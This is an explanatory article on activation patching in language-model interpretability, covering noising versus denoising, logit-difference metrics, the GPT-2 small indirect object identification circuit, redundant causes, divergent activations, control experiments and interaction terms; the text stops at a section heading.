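# Noising versus denoising and direct versus total effects in activation patching

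## Language model components, prompt pairs and patching

Activation patching is a technique for locating the parts of a neural network that produce a behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal values (the activations) from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations a person can follow. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. Researchers have applied it mostly to language models, and the results are hard to interpret without some idea of what those models contain.

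### What a language model contains

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

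*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, runs GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, on the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ..." (sixteen tokens plus a start marker). The model gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09, or a probability of 70%, and "John" a logit of 15.35, or 4.5%. The logit difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John", because e to the power 2.74 is roughly 15.

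Between tokens and logits sits the residual stream. Each token position has a vector (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small) that starts out as the embedding, a learned vector for the token plus one for its position. Every component of the model then adds its own output to that vector. At the end, leaving aside some constant terms,

final residual stream = embedding + outputs of 144 attention heads + outputs of 12 MLP layers

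*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself. A component in layer 9 reads the sum of everything that layers 0 to 8 have written. Changing one early output therefore changes the input of every later component, which causes many difficulties in interpreting patches.

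Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, so an experimenter can alter one without changing the other.

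A head attending to "Mary" copies something from the residual stream at that position, but not necessarily the word "Mary". By the later layers, the stream there may hold a lot of information unrelated to the word.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works within a single position. It reads the stream, passes it through a hidden layer of neurons with a non-linear activation, and adds the result back. In GPT-2 small, each layer has twelve heads followed by one MLP.

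The model normalises the final vector by subtracting its mean, dividing by a measure of its overall size, and applying a learned rescaling. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into logits. Only the division is nonlinear. Its divisor depends on the whole vector, so each component's contribution to a logit depends a little on what all the others added to the vector. Researchers often hold the divisor fixed and treat the step as linear.

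### A patching experiment, step by step

The natural next word after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary". Experimenters use activation patching to find out which parts of a model are responsible for predicting this word.

1. Choose a second prompt that matches the first except in one respect, for example by changing the second "John" to "Mary". The natural next word is now "John". The original is the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position plays the same part in both.
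2. Run the model on one of the prompts and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the other prompt. When the computation reaches the chosen site, say the output of one attention head at the final "to", overwrite the value there with the saved one, and let the run continue.
4. Read off a metric from the output and compare it with the same metric in the unpatched runs.
5. Repeat for the next site, often until every head or layer has had its turn.

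Activation patching traces only the differences between two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model stores the language, but may not affect the components that recall the fact. Neither patch can show how the model processes features that the two prompts share, even if those features are important to the behaviour.

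Some early work skipped the second prompt and added random noise to the token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches and favoured matched prompts. In clean runs on sentences like the one above, a set of heads that copy the answer gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Noise split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas swapping a name kept the normal pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on ordinary text.

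### Logit difference and the normalised score

The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one (here, "Mary" minus "John"). The experimenter keeps the labels "correct" and "incorrect" fixed in both runs, so a corrupted run that favours "John" has a negative logit difference.

To make patches comparable, researchers rescale:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

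where each term is a logit difference. A score of 0 means that the output sits at the corrupted level, and 1 means that it sits at the clean level. In TransformerLens's set of eight prompts the clean average is +3.55 and the corrupted average is −3.55. (The symmetry is by construction, since the corrupted set consists of the same eight prompts paired the other way round.) Suppose a patch into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −3.55 to −1.42. The score is (−1.42 + 3.55) / 7.10 = 0.3, so the patch has recovered 30% of the gap. Suppose another patch, this time into the clean run, lowers the difference from 3.55 to 2.13. The score is 0.8, a loss of 20%. Scores below 0 and above 1 can occur too, when a patch takes the output past one of the two reference levels.

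Averages hide some spread. The eight clean prompts have logit differences from 1.72 to 5.77.

The main reason not to use the probability of "Mary" as the metric is that components add to the residual stream, which changes the logits by an approximately fixed amount, while probability is exponential in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to one logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Probability would therefore give very different measures of the same contribution in different runs.

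Logit difference also cancels out anything that raises the logits of both names equally. A head that promotes names in general, because a name should come next, increases the probability of "Mary" without raising its logit relative to that of "John".

Some components push against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.05%. Restoring a harmful head's clean output in that run should lower the probability further, but it can barely fall any more. Using logit difference, they found both of the harmful heads already known in GPT-2 small, but they found neither using probability.

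Logit difference can also be misleading. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, and a patch that just damages the model tends to lower that logit. This raises the logit difference, so the damage looks like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this metric the most, but they recommend checking the two logits separately.

### Ablation

Researchers also use ablation, which removes an activation instead of replacing it with one from a matched run. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the value the same site takes on another input, so it is a form of patching.

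Setting an activation to zero is arbitrary, because later components may depend on its typical value as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that offset and removes only what varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset matters much as the choice of corrupted prompt does.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The John and Mary sentence is an example of indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, that is, a set of components that carries it out. The circuit has become a standard test case for patching methods. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave a higher logit to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the probability of the indirect object averaged 49%.

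The label IO marks the position of the indirect object ("Mary"), S1 and S2 mark the first and second mentions of the subject ("John"), and END marks the last token ("to"), where the model makes its prediction. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Mostly attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
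| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | copies information about the subject one position forward |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 | gives the same signal, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | brings the signal to END and turns the Name Movers away from the subject |
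| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | writes against the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | takes over copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

In the example, the Duplicate Token and Induction heads act at the second "John" and mark it as a repeat. The S-Inhibition heads move this information to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the Name Movers. This suppresses their attention to both mentions of "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it. Wang and colleagues traced these connections backwards from the logits using path patching, a method they introduced.

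The evidence is stronger for some heads' roles than for others. The Name Movers' role is well supported. When Wang and colleagues computed what each Name Mover would write if it attended perfectly to a name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Induction heads normally continue repeated sequences, promoting B after A B … A, but here they serve only as a pointer to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works. They speculate that the Negative Name Movers may help the model hedge against confident mistakes. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are labelled "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are so diffuse.

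The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers and describes only the attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model does depend on them in some way.

### Swapped names and unrelated names

Two corrupted versions of the IOI prompt recur in the experiments. The swapped-name version changes the subject of the second sentence to the other name: "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to". It is still a valid IOI prompt with one repeated name, but the right answer is now John. The ABC version replaces the original names with three unrelated ones: "Alice and Bob went to the store. Charlie gave a bottle of milk to". No name repeats, and nothing in the prompt singles out Alice or Bob as the recipient.

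A head whose output encodes only that some name is repeated should behave much the same on the clean and swapped prompts, so patching between them will barely detect its contribution. ABC prompts have no repeated name, so patching with them can reveal it. Wang and colleagues took their mean ablations over ABC sentences because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

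The corrupted baseline also changes with the choice of corrupted prompt. When the names are swapped, the "Mary" minus "John" logit difference is strongly negative. An ABC prompt contains neither name, so the difference should average somewhere near zero. A normalised score of 0.5 therefore represents a shift of about 3.5 logits with swapped names and about half that with ABC, so scores from the two should not be ranked together.

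An experiment by Wang and colleagues on the S-Inhibition heads shows how much the choice of prompt matters. They replaced the output of all four heads in the clean run, where the logit difference was 3.55, with outputs from various altered sentences. Random new names in the same pattern (as in "Alice and Bob … Alice") reduced the difference to 2.45. Exchanging the two names in the first clause while keeping the same subject in the second reduced it to −0.99. Making the indirect object the subject, as the swapped-name prompt does, reduced it to −3.16. The heads evidently carry both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and position counts for more. Testing only the random names would have made these heads seem fairly unimportant.

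Zhang and Nanda found a similar dependence when they searched for the circuit from scratch. Altering S2 revealed at most one of the three Name Movers, while altering S1 and IO revealed all three with almost every technique they tried.

After settling the prompts, the site and the metric, the experimenter still has to choose which run to patch and how far the change may travel. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, while denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores it. People often describe these as tests of whether a component is necessary or sufficient, respectively. After the patch, the experimenter can let every later component recompute its output from the altered residual stream, or hold the later components at their original values so that only the direct contribution to the logits changes.

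## Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted run

In every patch, the experimenter saves an activation from a source run and writes it into a destination run. With one clean and one corrupted prompt, the run on either prompt can be the source, so there are two possible experiments. They often give different results even though they look symmetric, a point Heimersheim and Nanda consider underrated.

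| | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Source run (supplies the activation) | corrupted | clean |
| Destination run (receives it) | clean | corrupted |
| Value overwritten | the site's clean value | the site's corrupted value |
| What the experimenter looks for | patches that break the behaviour | patches that restore it |
| Other names | resample ablation | causal tracing |

To noise an attention head in the John and Mary example, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the head's output with its output from the swapped-name prompt. If the logit difference drops well below its clean value of 3.55, the patch has damaged the behaviour. To denoise the same head, the experimenter runs the model on the swapped-name prompt, inserts the head's clean output, and measures how far the logit difference rises from −3.55.

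In both cases, the prompt also affects the output through the bypass, which consists of all paths from input to output that don't go through the patched site. The bypass is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising, and this difference explains most of the disagreements between the two methods.

Despite its name, noising doesn't involve random noise. The early method that added random noise to the token embeddings was a kind of denoising, because it used the noise to create the corrupted run and then restored clean activations one site at a time. "Causal tracing" has referred both to that method and to denoising in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term. Zero ablation and mean ablation are similar to noising, since they overwrite part of a clean run to see what breaks.

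### AND gates and OR gates

A component is usually called "necessary" if noising it, which removes its clean value, breaks the behaviour. It is called "sufficient" if denoising it, which restores the clean value of that component alone, brings the behaviour back. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a chatbot's answers during training) and defines the library's noising and denoising settings in these terms.

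Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit of three components, A, B and C, to show what this reading gets right and what it leaves out. A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. In the table below, 1 means that a component has its clean value and 0 means that it has its corrupted value.

| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
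| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under AND, noising finds both A and B, because C fails as soon as either one does. Denoising finds neither, because restoring A leaves B at its corrupted value and C stays at 0. Under OR it is the other way round. Noising A does nothing while B still has its clean value, but denoising either A or B brings C back. Patching C itself has an effect in both directions and under both gates, since nothing lies between C and the output. (In their paragraph on the OR case, Heimersheim and Nanda at one point write "denoising" where the logic requires "noising".)

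Noising A and denoising B put the circuit in the same state, with A at 0 and B at 1. The experiments differ only in whether they compare this state with the clean run or the corrupted run. If C is an AND gate, it is 0 in this state, so noising A changes C but denoising B does not.

An experimenter who uses only denoising on an AND-like circuit will therefore find C but miss everything that feeds into it. The same happens with only noising on an OR-like circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda expect both structures in real transformers. AND-like cases arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like cases arise when several heads do the same job in parallel or one is a backup for another.

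### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Their second example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In layer 0, attention head L0H0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In layer 1, MLP neuron L1N42 responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the logit of "Prize". No other part of the model affects the completion. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

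Noising finds every part of this circuit. Corrupting either embedding, the output of L0H0 or the output of L1N42 is enough to lose "Prize".

Denoising one site at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the output of L0H0 gives the neuron "Nobel" mixed with a random word, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" gives it "Peace" mixed with a random word. The neuron activates only when it receives both "Nobel" and "Peace", so neither restoration activates it. But restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back completely, even though the rest of the model is still processing random words.

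This works because L1N42's saved activation was computed from clean inputs, so it already includes the effects of the head and both embeddings. The same is true of any late site. In the extreme case, denoising the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always restores the output perfectly, but this doesn't show where the computation took place.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, a cut that all the relevant information has to cross. They illustrate this with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone. To restore "Prize" in a corrupted run, the experimenter only has to restore the connections from "Nobel" to L0H0 and from "Peace" to L1N42 together. L0H0 then computes the right output and passes it to L1N42. To keep "Prize" in a clean run while noising everything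 else, the experimenter has to leave the whole circuit intact, which means also sparing a third connection, from L0H0 to L1N42.

A strong denoising result late in a network shows that the information is present by that point, but not where the model computed it.

### Sufficient and necessary against what background

In these toy circuits every effect is all or nothing. Real results need more careful wording.

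A denoising result means a component is sufficient given the corrupted background. Suppose restoring one head on the swapped-name prompt brings back "Mary". The corrupted prompt is still an English sentence about two people and a gift, so whatever the model uses to recognise that a name should come next still works normally. The patch only has to supply the difference between the prompts. We wouldn't expect the same activation to produce "Mary" in an unrelated text, such as a recipe. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, includes this condition when it explains that a patch that shifts "The Colosseum is in" towards "Paris" was sufficient to do so "in the target context".

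Similarly, a noising result means that a component is necessary given the clean background. In the OR circuit, A is unnecessary only because B still has its clean value. If the experimenter breaks B first, A becomes necessary.

The result also depends on the prompt pair. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest adding two narrower sets of corrupted prompts to the Nobel example. "X Peace" replaces only the first word with a random one, and "Nobel Y" replaces only the second. Working through the circuit gives a different result for L0H0 with each set.

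| Corrupted prompt | Noising L0H0 | Denoising L0H0 | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Y | breaks "Prize" | no effect | necessary, not sufficient |
| X Peace | breaks "Prize" | restores "Prize" | necessary and sufficient |
| Nobel Y | no effect | no effect | neither |

The circuit is the same in all three rows. When the corrupted prompt is "X Peace", the neuron already has "Peace" and lacks only what the head supplies. When it is "Nobel Y", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching the head's output changes nothing.

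Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as typically low in sensitivity and noising as typically high, and they recommend prompts that differ only narrowly for exploratory work. This helps with both methods because, when the prompts differ in only one respect, restoring a single component is more likely to recover the behaviour, and fewer components can break it when corrupted.

Real effects are also graded. If restoring a head recovers 30% of the gap between the runs, the head is not sufficient for the behaviour in the ordinary sense of the word. The experimenter has to choose a cut-off to label it sufficient or insufficient, and that label is less informative than the percentage.

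The gates show that neither property implies the other, and measurements of the two can also differ in trained networks. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports ablation and patching experiments on the attention heads of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For head index 2, ablation did the most harm at a different layer from the one where restoration helped most. For heads 0 and 1, both effects peaked at layers 12–13 on a multiplication task.

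Even when tests of necessity and sufficiency agree on which layers matter, they may be testing different components. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes small transformers trained on invented biographies, where a rule might require anyone called Bob to be a builder. To test necessity, the researchers removed the attention from the final token to the word that triggered the rule, one layer at a time. This made completions that broke the rule more likely, especially in the early layers. To test sufficiency, they copied the entire output of a layer's attention block at the final token from a sentence that triggered a rule into one that didn't. This made the first sentence's completion more likely, again mostly in the early layers. But the first test removed a single attention weight, while the second transferred everything the attention block had written at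 that position, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't isolate the information about the rule. The tests therefore provide evidence that the attention link is necessary and that the block's output is sufficient, which is weaker than showing that either one is both necessary and sufficient.

### Redundant causes

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces some of these difficulties to the theory of causation behind the experiments. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account, an event E depends causally on an event C if two conditions hold: E would have occurred if C had, and E would not have occurred if C had not. A noising experiment tests the second condition, so it can miss a cause when the effect has more than one sufficient cause.

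Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither. This is an example of overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage of the term, which covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

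In a neural network, overdetermination can result from saturation. Suppose a neuron's output is a logistic function of its input, which is −3 before two earlier components each add 6. The output is about 0.05 with neither component, 0.95 with one and 1.00 with both. Noising either component lowers the output by about 0.05, which an experimenter could easily dismiss. Denoising either one raises it by about 0.9.

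Preemption is a different kind of redundancy. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a network, the equivalent is a backup component that stays inactive while the main one works. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component and miss the backup, which is true only if the backup is incomplete. A perfect backup would replace everything the main component contributed, so the output wouldn't change and ablation would find neither. The backups that researchers have observed in language models usually replace only part of that contribution, so ablation still finds the main component.

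Mueller's remedy is to count a component as a cause if either removing it harms the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. This builds on Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions. It works well for simultaneous causes, such as the two inputs to the saturated neuron, but less well for preemption if the experimenter activates components only by denoising. If a backup is inactive in the clean run, copying its clean activation into the corrupted run restores nothing. To find the backup, the experimenter has to disable the main component first or inject an activation from another input on which the backup is active.

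Even testing in both directions does not find every redundant cause. Suppose the output requires either A and B together or D and E together. Noising A has no effect because D and E are intact, and denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted. The same is true of the other three components, so testing one component at a time finds nothing in either direction. Denoising A and B together would restore the behaviour, and noising A and D together would break it. This is why Mueller argues for searching over sets of components. Testing all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small is manageable, but testing all of the roughly 2 × 10^43 possible subsets is not. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, but in this example a greedy search that adds one component at a time would have no basis for choosing the first one.

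It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Mueller concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. This argument is strong for heads that write directly to the logits, since the residual stream is a sum, but weaker for earlier components, whose outputs pass through later neurons and attention softmaxes that can saturate. If single-component noising misses causes, it probably misses more of them among these earlier components.

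Mueller also anticipates two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. Mueller replies that the omissions may not be random. If models tend to store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the method will systematically miss those kinds. The second objection is that neural networks are continuous, so a partial cause still shows a partial effect. But researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit, and this excludes redundant causes whose individual effects are small.

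### Damage that looks like an effect

Redundancy makes patching miss real causes. Patching can also produce false positives, because a patch can change the metric simply by damaging the model.

Suppose a patch disrupts the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name and the logit difference is 0. With the swapped-name prompt, 0 is exactly halfway between the corrupted and clean levels. A denoising patch with this effect would score 0.5, and the experimenter might conclude that the component recovers half the behaviour. A noising patch with this effect would also score 0.5, which would look like a loss of half the behaviour.

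With the unrelated names of the ABC prompt, the corrupted level is already near 0. The same damage in a denoising experiment would then score about 0, so no one would mistake it for restored behaviour. In a noising experiment, however, it would look like a complete loss of the behaviour. Swapped names guard against this error in noising, at least for large effects, because a patch that takes the clean run well below 0 must actively favour "John", which general damage is unlikely to do.

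Patches can also put the model into states it never reaches on ordinary inputs. For example, a denoised head adds its output for one sentence to a residual stream that the other heads computed from a different sentence. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that mixing activations in this way will usually produce unnatural ones eventually. A model's natural activations for some class of input might, when plotted in two dimensions, all lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of an activation at the far right of the circle with the vertical coordinate of one at the top gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. The problem never arises only if the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes.

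Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in real models with three related methods. They added the average difference between two classes, reconstructed activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into a larger set of features), and swapped values along learned directions. All three methods moved the activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another. They didn't run this comparison on ordinary swaps of whole head outputs, so the evidence for those swaps is the general proof, not a measurement.

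An unnatural activation isn't always a problem. If it differs from natural ones only in directions that don't affect the rest of the network, the difference doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless, although it could still matter for a claim about a particular intermediate step. They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the patch.

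They construct a small example. Four numbers a, b, c and d feed three units, each of which outputs its value if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network classifies an input as class A if the outputs add up to more than 0. The natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The natural inputs of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Unit 3 therefore never activates on natural inputs.

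The experimenter now tries to turn class B into class A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at 0, but unit 3 outputs 0.5 and the answer changes to class A. The intervention appears to succeed, but it works entirely through unit 3, which plays no part in recognising class A. The second class B input also changes to class A, but through unit 1. Simply copying a value from one input to another can also activate unit 3. For example, copying b from the second class A input into the first gives (1, 1, 1, 0), for which unit 3 outputs 1.

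An unnatural activation can have no visible effect in the experiment but still change the model's behaviour in another context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patched activations diverge from natural ones and repeating the intervention in various contexts. They also suggest checking whether a patch activates units that are normally silent, and projecting patched activations back towards the natural range to see whether the effect survives, which it doesn't in the small example. They acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence.

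Nadaf's library includes an automatic check based on this work. It measures how far each patched activation lies from natural ones, relative to their usual spread, and flags the distant ones. It classes a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. The distance is useful to know, but the classification is doubtful, because a patch to an important component may have a large effect for legitimate reasons and, as Grant and colleagues point out, a small effect in one context doesn't rule out a large one in another.

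Patching between matched prompts reduces the risk. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to ablation partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

### Control experiments

Researchers use several controls to check that an effect comes from the information in the patch and not from the disturbance it causes. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, uses two of them in a denoising-style experiment. The task is to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA, in which the third token repeats the first. The language model Gemma 2-2B gets 16.5% of its answers right when given one example of the ABA pattern, and almost all of them right when given ten. Copying the outputs of a set of attention heads from the ten-example run into the one-example run raised accuracy to 87.5%.

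The first control patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. Accuracy fell to 9.0%, so patching random heads in this model does some harm and doesn't restore accuracy. The result was less clear in Llama 3.1-8B, where patching random heads raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5%. With 200 prompts per condition, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the increase could be chance. Patching the circuit heads raised accuracy much more, to 94.5%.

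The second control changed the donor, the prompt that supplies the activations. Wessel used a donor with the same rule but entirely different tokens and patched only the heads that she says carry the abstract rule. In Gemma, the original donor raised accuracy from 16.5% to 70.5%, and the new one raised it to 54.0%, about 69% of the original donor's improvement. That part of the effect can't come from copying particular tokens. In Llama, both donors gave 83%, which suggests that the corresponding heads carry almost nothing specific to the tokens.

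These controls rule out different explanations. Patching random heads tests whether a patch anywhere in the model would have the same effect. It can't rule out that the chosen heads are unusually fragile, so that any foreign activation placed there would move the metric. Patching the same heads from a different donor tests this.

The expected effect of a mismatched donor depends on what it still shares with the original. Wessel's donor shared the rule, so an effect that survived the mismatch was informative. In other experiments the donor shares nothing relevant, and the effect should disappear. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how models check individual steps of a solution, takes its control donors from other problems but matches them by the type of error and, as closely as possible, by where the error occurs. Without that matching, donors might differ in effect only because their errors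 occur in different positions.

Some controls test the experimental procedure itself. Patching a run with its own activations should change nothing, so any change means the code has a bug. *RouteVerify* and *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) both include this check. Another control is to patch the activation from which the metric is directly computed, which should give a full effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models represent a user's expertise, reports an average of 1.01 on this test, where 1 is a complete transfer.

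Shuffling the donors can also expose a faulty metric. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* tested whether a patched output followed the donor prompt or the recipient prompt. Its first measure relied on subtraction and failed when donors were assigned at random. The recipient's own score entered both of the quantities being compared, so they would have been correlated whatever the patch did. The paper replaced this measure with a regression that estimates the influence of the donor and the recipient separately.

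A further control replaces the difference between donor and recipient with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector has as large an effect as the real difference, the effect probably comes from the size of the disturbance. *Encoded Early, Used Late* uses the same control to interpret negative results. When a patch in an early layer has no effect at the end of the network, the later layers may not use that particular information, or they may damp every disturbance from early layers. A random vector helps distinguish these two explanations.

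However, outperforming a random vector is a fairly weak test. Most random directions lead to activations that the model never produces on real text, so a random patch may fail for that reason alone. An activation from another ordinary prompt is a stricter comparison, because it comes from a real input and differs from the real donor mainly in what it encodes.

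## Why the two directions give different numbers

The noising and denoising effects of a component are calculated from the same four model outputs, and one line of algebra gives the exact difference between the two effects. The AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe are extreme cases, and most components of real models lie between them.

### Four outputs

Let Y(m, b) be the metric, usually the logit difference, when the component is in state m and the bypass is in state b. Each state is either 1 (clean activations) or 0 (corrupted activations).

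| Output | Component | Bypass | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1) | clean | clean | ordinary clean run |
| Y(0, 1) | corrupted | clean | noise the component in the clean run |
| Y(1, 0) | clean | corrupted | denoise the component in the corrupted run |
| Y(0, 0) | corrupted | corrupted | ordinary corrupted run |

For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering the head's layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP layer, it is the residual stream that the layer reads. Everything later in the network is recomputed from the sum of the component's output and the bypass.

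The two effects are:

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

Both measure what the model gains when the component has its clean activation instead of its corrupted one. They differ only in the state of the bypass. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction term:

interaction term = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction term. This holds for any network, metric and pair of prompts, because it follows from the definitions alone. A positive interaction means the component helps more when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and a negative one means it helps less.

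Suppose denoising a component raises the logit difference from −3.55 to −1.42, and noising the same component lowers it from 3.55 to 2.13. The denoising effect is 2.13 (30% of the gap between the two runs), the noising effect is 1.42 (20%), and the interaction term is −0.71 (−10%).

The whole gap has three parts:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = denoising effect + bypass effect + interaction term

The bypass effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), the improvement from a clean bypass while the component is still corrupted. In the example it is 2.13 − (−3.55) = 5.68. The component's effect alone (2.13), the bypass effect (5.68) and their interaction (−0.71) add up to the full gap of 7.10. The component restores 30% of the gap by itself and the bypass restores 80% by itself. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so the 30% is not the component's share of the behaviour.

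### Three toy cases

In the simplest examples, the component contributes a number m and the bypass contributes a number b. Each is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The results depend on how the rest of the network combines m and b.

| Output of the network | Y(0, 0) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(1, 1) | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| product, m × b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
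| capped sum, min(1, m + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| plain sum, m + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The product acts as an AND gate. Neither the component nor the bypass has any effect alone, so the whole gap comes from their interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone.

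The capped sum acts as an OR gate. The component and the bypass can each restore the output alone, so their separate effects add up to 2 although the gap is only 1. The interaction of −1 corrects for the double counting.

The direction of the patch doesn't matter when the output is a plain sum. The residual stream is a plain sum, so any interaction must come from what the model does with that sum afterwards.

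### Direct and indirect effects in medicine

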